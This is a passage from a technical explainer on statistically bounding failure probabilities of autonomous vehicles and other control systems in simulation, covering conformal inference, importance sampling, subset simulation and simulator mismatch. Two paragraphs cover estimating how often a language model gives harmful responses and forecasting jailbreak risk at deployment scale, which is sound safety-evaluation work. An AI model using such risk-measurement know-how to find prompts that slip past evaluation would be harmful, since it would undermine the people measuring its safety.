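If p₀ = 0.00002 and p₁ = 0.0001, every failure multiplies Λ by 5, and every successful run reduces it by 0.008%. Without any failures, the engineer accepts the system after about 36,800 runs, somewhat more than the fixed test requires. Each failure adds about 20,100 runs instead of ending the test. A car that fails in 1% of runs will typically have its second failure after about 200 runs, which raises Λ to almost 25, and the engineer rejects the car.

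If p lies in the grey zone between p₀ and p₁, either verdict is possible and the test may take a long time to reach one. Moving p₀ closer to p₁ narrows the zone but makes the test longer for good systems.

### Certifying a safety filter

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply conformal inference to the safety margin of each run instead of a surrogate's error, which is equivalent to counting failed runs. A safety filter lets an ordinary controller operate the system until its next action would lead to a dangerous state, then hands control to a backup policy trained for safety. The filter recognises dangerous states using a value function, which estimates the smallest safety margin the system would have from a given state onward if the backup policy took over.

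Tabbara and colleagues train the value function by reinforcement learning, so it may overestimate the safety margin. They compare its estimates with the margins the backup policy achieves from 10,000 simulated states. The filter subtracts a high percentile of the overestimates from the value function before deciding whether to intervene.

In a driving simulation, a car has to overtake a slower vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one and staying on the road. Five value functions were trained from different random initial weights but were otherwise identical in setup, and the filter based on each was tested in 50 trials with ε = 0.06. The filters failed in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22% of trials, compared with 46% for the ordinary controller, which has no mechanism for avoiding the other vehicles. An ensemble that follows the backup policy estimated to be safest at each step failed in 4%, close to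 the best single filter's 2%.

The filter with the 22% failure rate also had the largest correction. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that this correction made it intervene very early, in situations that were rare in its backup policy's training. The correction changes which states the system visits, so calibrating the value function doesn't guarantee that the complete system is safe. The researchers add a separate certification stage to address this.

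For certification they simulate the finished system n times and record the smallest safety margin in each run. Suppose k runs fail. The nonconformity score is minus the margin, so failures have scores of zero or more. They set the threshold at the highest score among the runs that stayed safe, which is the (n − k)-th smallest of all n scores and corresponds to ε = (k + 1)/(n + 1). Since the threshold is negative, any new run with a score at or below it is safe. From this, Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the safe fraction 1 − p follows the distribution

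Beta(n − k, k + 1).

The distribution depends only on the number of runs and the number of failures. It doesn't depend on the value function or the size of the margins, so it would be the same whether the car missed the other vehicles by a centimetre or by ten metres.

Read literally, the theorem can't be right. A finished system's safe fraction is a fixed but unknown number. If a system never fails, that number is exactly 1, but every set of 50 runs gives k = 0 and the theorem assigns the safe fraction the distribution Beta(50, 1), with a mean of 98%. The Beta distribution for conformal coverage describes how a threshold's coverage varies between calibration sets when the engineer fixes the threshold's rank beforehand, but Tabbara and colleagues choose the rank after counting the failures. They also treat the threshold's coverage as the safe fraction, although a new run can be safe with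 a smaller margin than any safe run in the sample.

The lower end of the distribution still gives a bound on p. One minus its δ quantile, the value that a draw from the distribution falls below with probability δ, is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on p. The ensemble failed in 2 of 50 trials, so the distribution is Beta(48, 3). Its 5% quantile is 87.9%, so p is at most 12.1% with 95% confidence. For the best single filter, which failed once, the bound is 9.1%. There are too few trials to show that either is better than the other.

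The upper end doesn't have the same interpretation, because the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the safe fraction comes from Beta(n − k + 1, k). The whole curve describes a Bayesian's belief about the safe fraction only if the prior density is proportional to 1/(1 − p), which favours unsafe systems. A uniform prior would give Beta(n − k + 1, k + 1).

Tabbara and colleagues show that the curve narrows as n grows. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they can't bring the bound below the system's actual failure rate. If the ensemble kept failing in 4% of runs, certifying p ≤ 5% would take about 1,300 runs.

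### What the surrogate is good for

Lindemann and colleagues mention the Clopper–Pearson bound for yes-or-no outcomes, but say they are mainly interested in quantities such as robustness, which carry more information. That information helps with other questions, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to bound a rare failure.

One of these is how close the system comes to failing. For any margin c, the argument behind the central inequality also gives

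P(ρ(θ) ≤ c) ≤ P(L(θ) ≤ c) + ε.

A single calibration covers every margin c at once, so the engineer can bound the probability of stopping with less than half a metre to spare, or less than two metres, without choosing the margins beforehand. Lindemann and colleagues describe a way to do this without a surrogate, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It bounds the gap between a quantity's observed and true distributions across all values simultaneously. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed share at every margin. The surrogate's calibration term in the braking example is 0.32 points, so an accurate surrogate gives a much tighter bound for small margins.

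A surrogate also shows which conditions to avoid. Suppose the car is unreliable on ice and the doubtful share is 10%. The bound for all of D is then more than 10%, which is useless as a safety claim. Failures outside the doubtful conditions still have a total probability of at most 0.32%. If the engineer forbids driving in doubtful conditions, the failure probability in the remaining 90% is therefore at most 0.32/0.9, or about 0.36%. This step is valid because, with calibration-conditional coverage, the 0.32% applies to the engineer's own calibration set.

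As with the union of safe regions, the engineer could instead certify the permitted conditions by counting failures in fresh runs. A thousand runs without a failure would give a bound of 0.30%.

Qin and colleagues suggest a similar use for their region labels. If a supervisory controller sets some of the system's parameters, the map provides conditional contracts, under which the system meets its specification with the stated probability as long as the parameters stay in a certain region. Such contracts can form part of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Qin and colleagues also propose using the surrogate for debugging and for finding which parameters matter most.

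Finally, doubtful conditions are a good place to look for failures. If most of them combine high speed with friction below 0.5, an engineer can concentrate further simulations there, but those runs need importance weights before they can contribute to an estimate of p.

### From runs to hours and miles

Safety requirements often limit failures per hour or per mile of operation, whereas p is the failure probability per run. If a run represents t hours, the expected number of failing runs per hour is p/t. An hour contains 360 ten-second runs, so even p = 0.0001 means 0.036 failing runs per hour, or about one every 28 hours, which can be far too high for a car.

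This conversion does not require successive runs to be independent, because expected counts add even when runs are dependent. However, each ten-second stretch of real driving must begin in a state that follows D, which is hard to arrange because each stretch begins where the previous one ended. A controller that slowly drifts towards the kerb creates starting positions that an engineer might not think to sample. A failure that takes 30 seconds to develop may not appear in any ten-second run.

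The probability of getting through a whole day without a failure depends on whether runs fail independently. An eight-hour day contains 2,880 ten-second runs. If each fails independently with probability 0.0001, at least one will fail on 25% of days. If failures cluster in fog, fewer days will have a failure, but those days may have several. Without assuming independence, the engineer can only add up the probabilities, which gives a bound of at most 28.8% of days with a failure.

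The braking simulation covers a single event, not a stretch of time, so converting its failure probability into a rate per mile requires knowing how often that event occurs. If a car has to brake for an obstacle once every 1,000 miles and fails to stop in at most one case in 10,000, these events cause at most one failure per 10 million miles. The frequency has to come from driving data, which adds sampling error. The engineer also has to add the failures from every other situation.

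### Road deaths as a target

US road deaths give an idea of the scale of a real requirement. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency, puts the number of deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. Suppose deaths occur independently and at a constant rate per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

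2.996 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 272 million miles

without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. With the rate at that time, 1.09, they arrived at 275 million miles, which would have taken 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

The robotaxi company Waymo has now covered almost exactly this distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. But the formula for a clean record doesn't apply, because the news site tucson.com, in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and died after a passing car ran over them. It is hard to blame the Waymo, but the national figure includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison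 has to count this one.

One death in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.37 per 100 million, about a third of the national figure of 1.10. The 95% upper bound is 1.75, which is still above the national figure. With one death, the fleet would need 431 million miles to lower the bound to 1.10. The crash data in the article cover only June 2025 to May 2026, and any death outside that period would raise the requirement again. The national rate also changes. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, although the first-quarter rate tends to be lower than the full-year rate. Lowering the bound to 0.99 would take 303 million miles with no deaths.

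Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average because crash rates differ greatly between places. Its own human benchmarks use the counties where it operates, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The unit of comparison also matters. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo therefore compares the number of vehicles involved in crashes per mile, whereas the NHTSA rate counts people killed. The calculation above shows how much driving a fatality target requires, but not whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the same streets.

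Bounding the rate of a more frequent outcome takes much less driving. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance and in the same areas. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.21. Crashes of any severity require even less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. An engineer can't infer the fatality rate directly from these results, because a system might prevent most minor crashes and still have a rare fault that kills.

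At an average of 30 miles per hour, a ten-second simulation covers a twelfth of a mile. Simulating 272 million miles would therefore take about 3.3 billion runs, and none of them could include a death. With 10,000 computers simulating in real time, this would take 38 days, and nearly all of the runs would be uneventful.

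## Can simulations be aimed at failures without losing the guarantee?

Most random simulations of a safe car are uneventful. An engineer would rather simulate icy roads and short gaps, where the car might fail. Failures will then occur more often than under the operating distribution D, so the engineer has to correct for this before drawing conclusions about p.

### Sampling ice on purpose

Importance sampling draws conditions from a different distribution, Q, and multiplies each result by its importance weight:

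w(θ) = density of θ under D / density of θ under Q.

To estimate p, the engineer adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs.

Suppose ice has a probability of 0.1% under D, and the car fails in 10% of icy runs and in no others, so that p is 0.0001. In 10,000 plain runs, the engineer can expect ten on ice and one failure, so the estimate could easily be zero or twice the true value. If Q puts half of the runs on ice, each icy run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and every other run has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. About 5,000 icy runs then give about 500 failures, and the estimate is

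500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001.

Its standard error is about 4% of p. Plain sampling would need about 5.3 million runs to match that.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* notes that the weighted estimate is right on average only if Q can produce every failure that D can. Simulating only ice would miss every other failure. Even with half the runs on ice, one failure on an ordinary road would add 1.998/10,000, or about 0.0002, and triple the estimate. The small standard error reflects only the failures the engineer has seen and does not account for rarer ones with large weights.

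A guaranteed upper bound has to make that allowance. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ after n runs:

p ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Here m is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. To keep W small, the method draws a share 1 − α of the runs from D itself, which caps every weight at 1/(1 − α).

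In the ice example, with δ = 0.05, the three terms are 0.00010, 0.00001 and 0.00172, which add up to about 0.0018. One failure in 10,000 plain runs gives a bound of 0.00047. Concentrating on ice therefore gives a much better estimate of p but a worse guarantee. The guarantee is worse partly because the inequality is loose for small samples. Using a separate binomial bound for each type of road instead lowers the total to 0.00085. Nearly all of this comes from the ordinary roads, where 5,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a rare one.

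Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated quadrotor that fails in about 1.37% of runs. They used a Gaussian process to learn where failures tend to occur and aimed 15% of the runs at that region. With a million runs and δ set to one in a million, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from counting. This is an improvement, but on a system that fails fairly often. If no run fails, only the last term of the bound remains. With the same 15% share and δ = 0.05, that term is about 10/n, more than three times the 3/n from counting.

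### Finding the rare failures

In the ice example, the engineer already knew where the car was likely to fail. When the engineer doesn't know, subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, can use robustness to search for failures in stages. The engineer simulates 1,000 runs from D and keeps the 100 with the lowest robustness. The method generates new runs by making small random changes to the conditions of these 100, and accepts or rejects each change so that the new runs follow D restricted to robustness below the cutoff for the lowest tenth. The engineer then keeps the lowest tenth of the new runs and repeats the process. If robustness reaches zero after four stages, the estimate of p is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, from about 4,000 runs. Plain sampling would need tens of thousands for a rough estimate. Subset simulation assumes that lower robustness leads towards failure,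 so it can miss a software fault that occurs among runs with high robustness.

The cross-entropy method learns Q in similar stages, each of which simulates a batch of runs and shifts Q towards the most dangerous ones. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied it to a car on a simulated highway with five other vehicles, and a neural network trained on recorded traffic drove them. About 500 numbers described the conditions of each run, most of them weights of that network. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. In runs drawn from the learned Q, other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove faster. The learned Q produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

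The speed-up doesn't count the runs used to learn Q. For a controller that used laser sensors, learning took 100 batches of 5,000 runs. A further 100,000 runs then gave an estimate of 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9 in a million. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.6 in a million. For a second controller, which used camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the first. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and the 50,000 evaluation runs gave a smaller standard error than 70,000 plain runs would have.

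A recent successor adapts the test to the car as it drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test site. At dangerous moments, the simulator makes one nearby vehicle more likely to do something reckless, while the others behave normally. About 3,500 laps gave a weighted estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

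Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that the weight of a lap is the product of a ratio for every time step. Such products can vary enormously. For example, a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000. This is one reason why changing only one vehicle at a time helps. The simulator uses a model of human driving in place of the tested car to identify dangerous manoeuvres, so it may miss failures specific to the car's software. The study doesn't measure a speed-up over plain sampling. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulated traffic would also have revealed the problem. A car as safe as a human driver, with one crash every 330,000 miles, would be a harder test.

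Importance sampling can do much better when the events are far rarer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model produces a specified kind of output from a fixed prompt. The method changes the model's weights to make that output more likely, then corrects for the change. The correction is possible because both versions of the model give the exact probability of any text. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate from a small model, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across the events. That accuracy is useful for such rare events, but it isn't a guaranteed bound, and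 Yang and colleagues could measure it only because they knew the true probabilities.

Some searches skip the weighting. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), researchers added noise to a commercial truck's perception of a nearby vehicle. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain runs, but one search method made it crash in 94.6% of 300 runs and another in 3.1%. Such searches, known as falsification, find failures without estimating p, so the best available bound on p under this noise model is still the one from the 2,000 plain runs, about 0.15%.

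Weighted estimates also become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions, according to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025). *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of distributions to cover such regions and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ in its numerical examples.

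### Giving each calibration error a weight

Conformal inference can also use aimed runs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends it to calibration runs drawn from Q and a new run drawn from D. This is a covariate shift because the simulator responds to a given θ in the same way whether θ was drawn from Q or D.

The ordinary proof relied on every run being equally likely to be the new one. To see what changes, pool the n calibration runs with the new run and forget which is which. If run i is the new one, then D produced θᵢ and Q produced all the others. The density of that arrangement is w(θᵢ) times the density of Q producing all n+1 conditions. Only the factor w(θᵢ) depends on i, so

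P(run i is the new one) = w(θᵢ) / (w(θ₁) + … + w(θₙ) + w(θ)),

where θ is the condition of the actual new run. If all the weights are equal, this is 1/(n+1), as before.

If the engineer knew all n+1 scores, they could add up these probabilities from the smallest score upwards until the total reached 1 − ε, at some score d. The new score would then be at most d with probability at least 1 − ε. Since the new score is unknown, the method places its probability at infinity instead. Moving probability upwards can never lower d, so the guarantee still holds. It remains marginal, and d now depends on θ through w(θ).

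Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using 5,000 random splits and ε = 0.1. They resampled the test data so that some conditions became more frequent. Ordinary intervals then contained the true value only 82.2% of the time, while weighted intervals reached 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split, because a few heavy runs count for more than many light ones. A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of unweighted runs is

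(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

For 1,000 calibration runs in the ice example, half of them on ice, this gives about 501, so the icy runs add almost nothing to a guarantee over D.

The probability at infinity also limits how small ε can be. If it exceeds ε, the probabilities on the calibration scores add up to less than 1 − ε and the interval is infinite. The weights of the 1,000 runs add up to about 1,000, so the probability at infinity for a new run on an ordinary road is 1.998/1,001.998, or 0.2%. The run's interval is finite only if ε is at least 0.2%, whereas 1,000 plain runs would have allowed an ε of 0.1%. For ε = 0.0001, the engineer needs about 10,000 calibration runs on ordinary roads, in addition to the icy ones.

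No other choice of Q avoids this problem. The calibration weights average about 1, so they add up to about n. The average of 1/w(θ) over D is at most 1, so 1/w(θ) can be 2 or more for at most half of the conditions, weighted by D. For the rest, w(θ) is above 1/2 and the probability at infinity is above roughly 1/(2n+1). Finite intervals for these conditions therefore require at least about 1/(2ε) calibration runs.

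### Letting the surrogate choose the next run

Structural engineers often estimate failure probabilities with far fewer simulations than this. They use AK-MCS, an active-learning method that selects each new simulation using a Gaussian process (Kriging) fitted to the earlier ones. In *AK-MCS-C²*, Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026) replace AK-MCS's Gaussian error estimates with conformal intervals and describe the resulting bounds on the failure probability as certified.

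The method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 conditions from D without simulating them. Simulate 20 of them and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
2. For each simulated run, predict its result from a Gaussian process fitted to all the others. The nonconformity score is the size of the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. A formula gives these leave-one-out predictions without any refitting.
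3. Use the leave-one-out predictions and scores to put an interval around the robustness at each of the 10,000 conditions.
4. Among the conditions whose interval contains zero, simulate the one with the widest interval, then refit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two bounds below are at most 0.001 apart.

The lower bound on p is the share of the 10,000 conditions whose whole interval is at or below zero. The upper bound also includes those whose interval contains zero. The estimate of p is the share of conditions where the Gaussian process predicts a failure.

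Leave-one-out intervals suit this setting because every simulation is used for both training and calibration. In the J+GP variant, each leave-one-out surrogate gives a prediction of the robustness at θ and a margin, equal to its standard deviation at θ times the score of the run it left out. The interval runs from a low quantile of the predictions minus their margins to a high quantile of the predictions plus their margins. If the runs are exchangeable, its marginal coverage is at least 1 − 2ε. The minmax variant applies these margins to the lowest and highest predictions instead. This widens the interval but raises the guaranteed coverage to 1 − ε.

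Jaber and colleagues compared both variants with two standard criteria for choosing the next run. The U criterion divides the predicted robustness by its standard deviation, picks the condition where the absolute value of this ratio is smallest, and stops once that value is at least 2 everywhere. The expected feasibility function (EFF) favours conditions where the Gaussian process predicts robustness close to zero. The table gives the median error in the estimate of p over 50 repetitions, with the median number of simulations in brackets.

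| Benchmark | True p | U | EFF | J+GP | Minmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch, k = 6 | 0.00446 | −0.2% (59) | +2.0% (51) | +0.9% (58) | +0.9% (66) |
| Four-branch, k = 7 | 0.00223 | −8.1% (47) | −3.6% (47) | −3.6% (47) | −5.8% (53) |
| Modified Rastrigin | 0.0730 | −25.7% (409) | +0.7% (564) | +0.6% (525) | −0.3% (541) |
| Oscillator | 0.0390 | −1.7% (118) | +5.5% (32) | −1.5% (99) | −1.5% (105) |

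The first three problems have two variables and the oscillator has six. In the four-branch problem, k sets how far out two of the four failure boundaries lie. With a failure probability of p = 0.00446, 58 plain runs would probably produce no failures, so an estimate within 1% is impressive.

The Rastrigin problem has many separate failure regions. The U criterion stopped before finding all of them, because the Gaussian process showed little uncertainty in places it had never sampled, and the resulting estimate of p was 25.7% too low. The conformal intervals stayed wide in those places, so the conformal method kept sampling. EFF did equally well on this problem, but it stopped too early on the oscillator, after 32 runs.

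### Is the bound certified?

The estimates are good, but a certificate has to hold even when the surrogate is wrong. Every experiment used ε = 0.1, so the intervals have 90% coverage and may be wrong for a tenth of the conditions. The largest failure probability in the study is 0.073, so every failure could be in that tenth.

A bound on p must add the miscoverage level to the doubtful share. For the first benchmark, this raises the upper bound from about 0.005 to about 0.105, more than 20 times the true value. The J+GP variant guarantees only 80% coverage, so its bound would be about 0.205.

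The reported bounds also leave out the sampling error in the 10,000 conditions. With p = 0.00223, about 22 of these are failures, and that number varies by about a fifth by chance. The estimates from the two conformal variants did vary by about 23% between repetitions. The permitted gap of 0.001 between the bounds is also almost half of this p.

Even the 90% is in doubt, because the method uses earlier results to choose which conditions to simulate. The simulated conditions cluster near the boundary between success and failure, while the 10,000 conditions follow D. The leave-one-out errors therefore come from conditions that are unusual under D, and the runs are no longer exchangeable with a new run. This is known as feedback covariate shift.

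The importance weights of Tibshirani and colleagues do not fix this directly. The earlier results fully determine which condition the method picks next, so every other condition has zero probability of being picked and its weight is undefined. A version that picked at random, with a known positive probability for every condition, would at least have finite weights. Jaber and colleagues leave a weighted correction for later work.

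They did measure coverage at the end of each run, and the medians were as follows.

| Benchmark | J+GP | Minmax |
|---|---|---|
| Four-branch, k = 6 | 73.9% | 88.6% |
| Four-branch, k = 7 | 74.9% | 90.5% |
| Modified Rastrigin | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| Oscillator | 80.0% | 90.5% |

On three of the four benchmarks, J+GP's median coverage was between 74% and 80% at a nominal level of 90%. The variant guarantees only 80%, so Jaber and colleagues describe the low figures on the four-branch problems as expected, but two of the medians are below 80%. On the oscillator, coverage started near 90% and fell as the runs gathered near the boundary. Jaber and colleagues suggest this may be a sign that exchangeability no longer held.

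They reply that the damage is limited in practice, because the wider minmax intervals absorb the shift and coverage declines slowly. They conclude that the minmax variant's coverage stays "on or above" 90% throughout, although their table shows 88.6% on one benchmark. More importantly, they could measure coverage only because each benchmark is a formula they could evaluate at all 10,000 conditions. For a slow simulator, they suggest relying on the benchmark results as prior evidence or setting aside some simulations to check the calibration.

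The first suggestion assumes that the engineer's system resembles these four functions. The second can restore a real guarantee, provided that the extra runs are random draws from D and are not used to choose the others. But it again requires many simulations. For a miscoverage level of 0.002, close to the smallest p in the study, a guarantee that holds on average needs at least 499 extra runs, and one that holds with 95% confidence needs at least 1,497, compared with the roughly 50 runs the method itself used.

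### Why no sampling plan escapes the cost

A better algorithm can't avoid running this many simulations unless it assumes something about where failures occur. To prove this, suppose that 1/p is a whole number and divide the conditions into 1/p sets, each with probability p under D. If only friction varies, for example, 1,000 bands of friction could each have a probability of 0.001.

Any fixed sampling plan Q gives these sets probabilities that add up to 1. At least one set therefore has a probability of p or less under Q. Now imagine a car that always fails in that set and behaves exactly like a flawless car everywhere else. Its failure probability under D is p, but each run misses the set with probability at least 1 − p. All n independent runs miss it with probability at least

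(1 − p)ⁿ.

When that happens, every result, including the robustness values, is the same as for the flawless car. A method that would certify the flawless car as failing less often than p must also certify the faulty one. So keeping the chance of this mistake below δ takes as many runs as counting does, which is 2,995 for p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

Using earlier results to choose the next run doesn't help either. Suppose the conditions are divided into millions of tiny cells with equal probability under D, and the car fails in a random selection of them with total probability p. Until a run fails, the results give no clue to where the failing cells are. Any new cell the engineer tries has a probability of about p of being one of them, so n runs miss them all with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. This is an average over all possible selections, so at least one selection must be that hard to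 find. The argument applies to AK-MCS-C², subset simulation and any surrogate, however accurate it is on the runs so far.

### What an assumption can save

Real cars don't usually fail in randomly scattered cells, and an engineer who can justify an assumption about the failures may need far fewer runs.

One such assumption is smoothness. For the braking car with a gap of 26 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second, suppose the engineer knows that robustness changes by at most 45 metres per unit of friction between 0.5 and 0.8. A single run at friction 0.65 has a robustness of 7.7 metres, so the car can't fail at any friction within 7.7/45 = 0.17 of that value. This covers the whole range, so one simulation is enough to prove it safe. Covering the space takes many more runs when there are many parameters, and a software fault that makes robustness jump would invalidate the argument. The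 Gaussian process in AK-MCS-C² relies on a weaker version of the same assumption, that nearby conditions give similar results.

Knowing the failure region can save almost as much. If the engineer can show that the car fails only on ice, which has a probability of 0.1% under D, then 29 runs on ice without a failure limit the failure rate there to 10% with 95% confidence. The overall failure probability p is then at most 0.0001, a bound that would otherwise take 29,956 failure-free runs sampled from D. But the engineer needs another way, such as a proof, to establish that the car never fails on other roads.

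A third option is to assume a shape for the tail of the robustness distribution. Extreme-value theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which results pass a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. An engineer can fit this distribution to near misses and extrapolate to failures. If x is how far robustness falls below a chosen threshold, then

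P(shortfall > x, given that robustness is below the threshold) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite value.

Suppose that none of 10,000 braking runs fails, but 100 of them have a robustness below 2 metres, with an average shortfall of 0.4 metres. A run fails if its shortfall exceeds 2 metres. With ξ = 0, the estimated failure probability is 0.01 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.00007, well below the upper bound of 0.0003 that counting failures can guarantee. However, the estimate depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ.

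| Shape ξ | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.0000013 |
| 0 | 0.000067 |
| 0.2 | 0.00017 |

All three rows match the average shortfall of 0.4 metres. With only 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data would hardly distinguish between the rows, even though the highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. The extrapolation also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of the near misses. A fault that occurs only in a narrow range of friction values, with no near misses around it, would not show up in the tail.

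Jones and colleagues applied extreme-value extrapolation to language models in 2025. Prompts differ in how likely they are to elicit a harmful response, and a widely used model will eventually receive some that are much riskier than any in a small test. Yang and colleagues describe the approach as extrapolating these probabilities to larger deployments to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries. The forecast can cover far more queries than anyone could test, but it is reliable only if the riskiest prompts in use continue the pattern of the riskiest ones in the test. If users discover a kind of attack that the test prompts did not include, the forecast will be too low.

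## How much does the bound weaken when the simulator's distribution is wrong?

Almost every bound so far assumes that the world matches the simulator exactly, and no real road does. Even careful copies of test sets differ from the originals, and a simulator has far more to copy. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published models' error rates rose by 50 to 100% on the new sets.

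### Three kinds of simulator error

The simulator of the braking car could be wrong in three ways:

- **Wrong frequencies.** Real roads are icy more often than D assumes, but the simulator is right about what the car does on ice. This is a covariate shift.
- **Wrong results.** The simulator leaves out a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act. With a gap of 26 metres, a speed of 15 metres per second and a friction of 0.5, the real car travels 3 metres further than the simulated one. Its robustness is −0.5 metres instead of 2.5.
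- **Missing conditions.** Friction in the simulations ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, but a real road covered in wet ice has a friction of 0.1.

Weighting the calibration errors can correct for wrong frequencies if the engineer knows the right ones. It can't correct wrong results, because the simulated run at friction 0.5 has a robustness of 2.5 metres whatever its weight. Nor can it make up for missing conditions, because there is no run at friction 0.1 to weight more heavily.

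The kind of error also depends on what θ records. Suppose the brakes are hot more often in reality than in the simulations. If θ leaves out brake temperature, the same θ gives different results in simulation and in reality, and weighting by θ doesn't help. If θ includes temperature and the simulator models hot brakes correctly, only the frequencies are wrong, and the right weights can correct them. But each entry added to θ makes those weights harder to find.

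### Estimating the weights

Suppose ice occurs in 0.1% of runs under D but in 2% of runs in a real winter. Each icy run then has an importance weight of 20, and every other run has a weight of about 0.98. With 1,000 calibration runs from D, of which about one is icy, the weighted interval for a new icy run is finite only if ε is at least about 2%.

The engineer usually has to estimate the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate them in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* for a method that learns a temporal-logic formula from labelled trajectories. The formula sorts new trajectories into two classes, such as normal and anomalous, by the sign of their robustness. Conformal inference then determines when the robustness is too close to zero to rule out either class.

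To estimate a trajectory's weight, the method measures two distances: one to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data, and one to its k-th nearest neighbour in a small set of trajectories from deployment. The weight is the ratio of the training distance to the deployment distance, raised to the power of the number of dimensions. If the training distance is twice the deployment distance, the weight is 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Small errors in the distances can therefore change the weights greatly, so Wang and colleagues clip the weights to a fixed range.

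Their coverage guarantee assumes exact weights, an unchanged labelling rule, and training data that cover every kind of trajectory met in deployment. Clipped weight estimates are not exact, so they violate the first assumption. Their threshold formula also omits the probability that the weighted method places at infinity. With 100 equally weighted calibration runs and ε = 0.05, the formula would select the 95th-smallest score, which gives average coverage of 95/101, or 94.1%, instead of the intended 95%.

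In Wang and colleagues' experiments on a naval dataset and a robot that puts a block in a basket, weighted and ordinary calibration gave almost the same results. They had already refined the formula on deployment data, which they suggest made the calibration and test scores similar. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well estimated weights restore coverage after a large shift.

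### Allowing for any shift up to a given size

Robust conformal inference, which Cauchois and colleagues developed, assumes that the real distribution lies within a distance τ of the simulated one. It makes the half-width d large enough for every distribution within that distance, so the engineer doesn't need to know what is wrong with the simulator.

The distance is an f-divergence. For each possible outcome, let r be its probability density in reality divided by its density in the simulator. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Then

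D_f = the average of f(r) over runs from the simulator.

If the two distributions are the same, r is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Three common choices of f are:

- ½|r − 1|, which gives the total variation distance
- r ln r, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence
- (r − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence.

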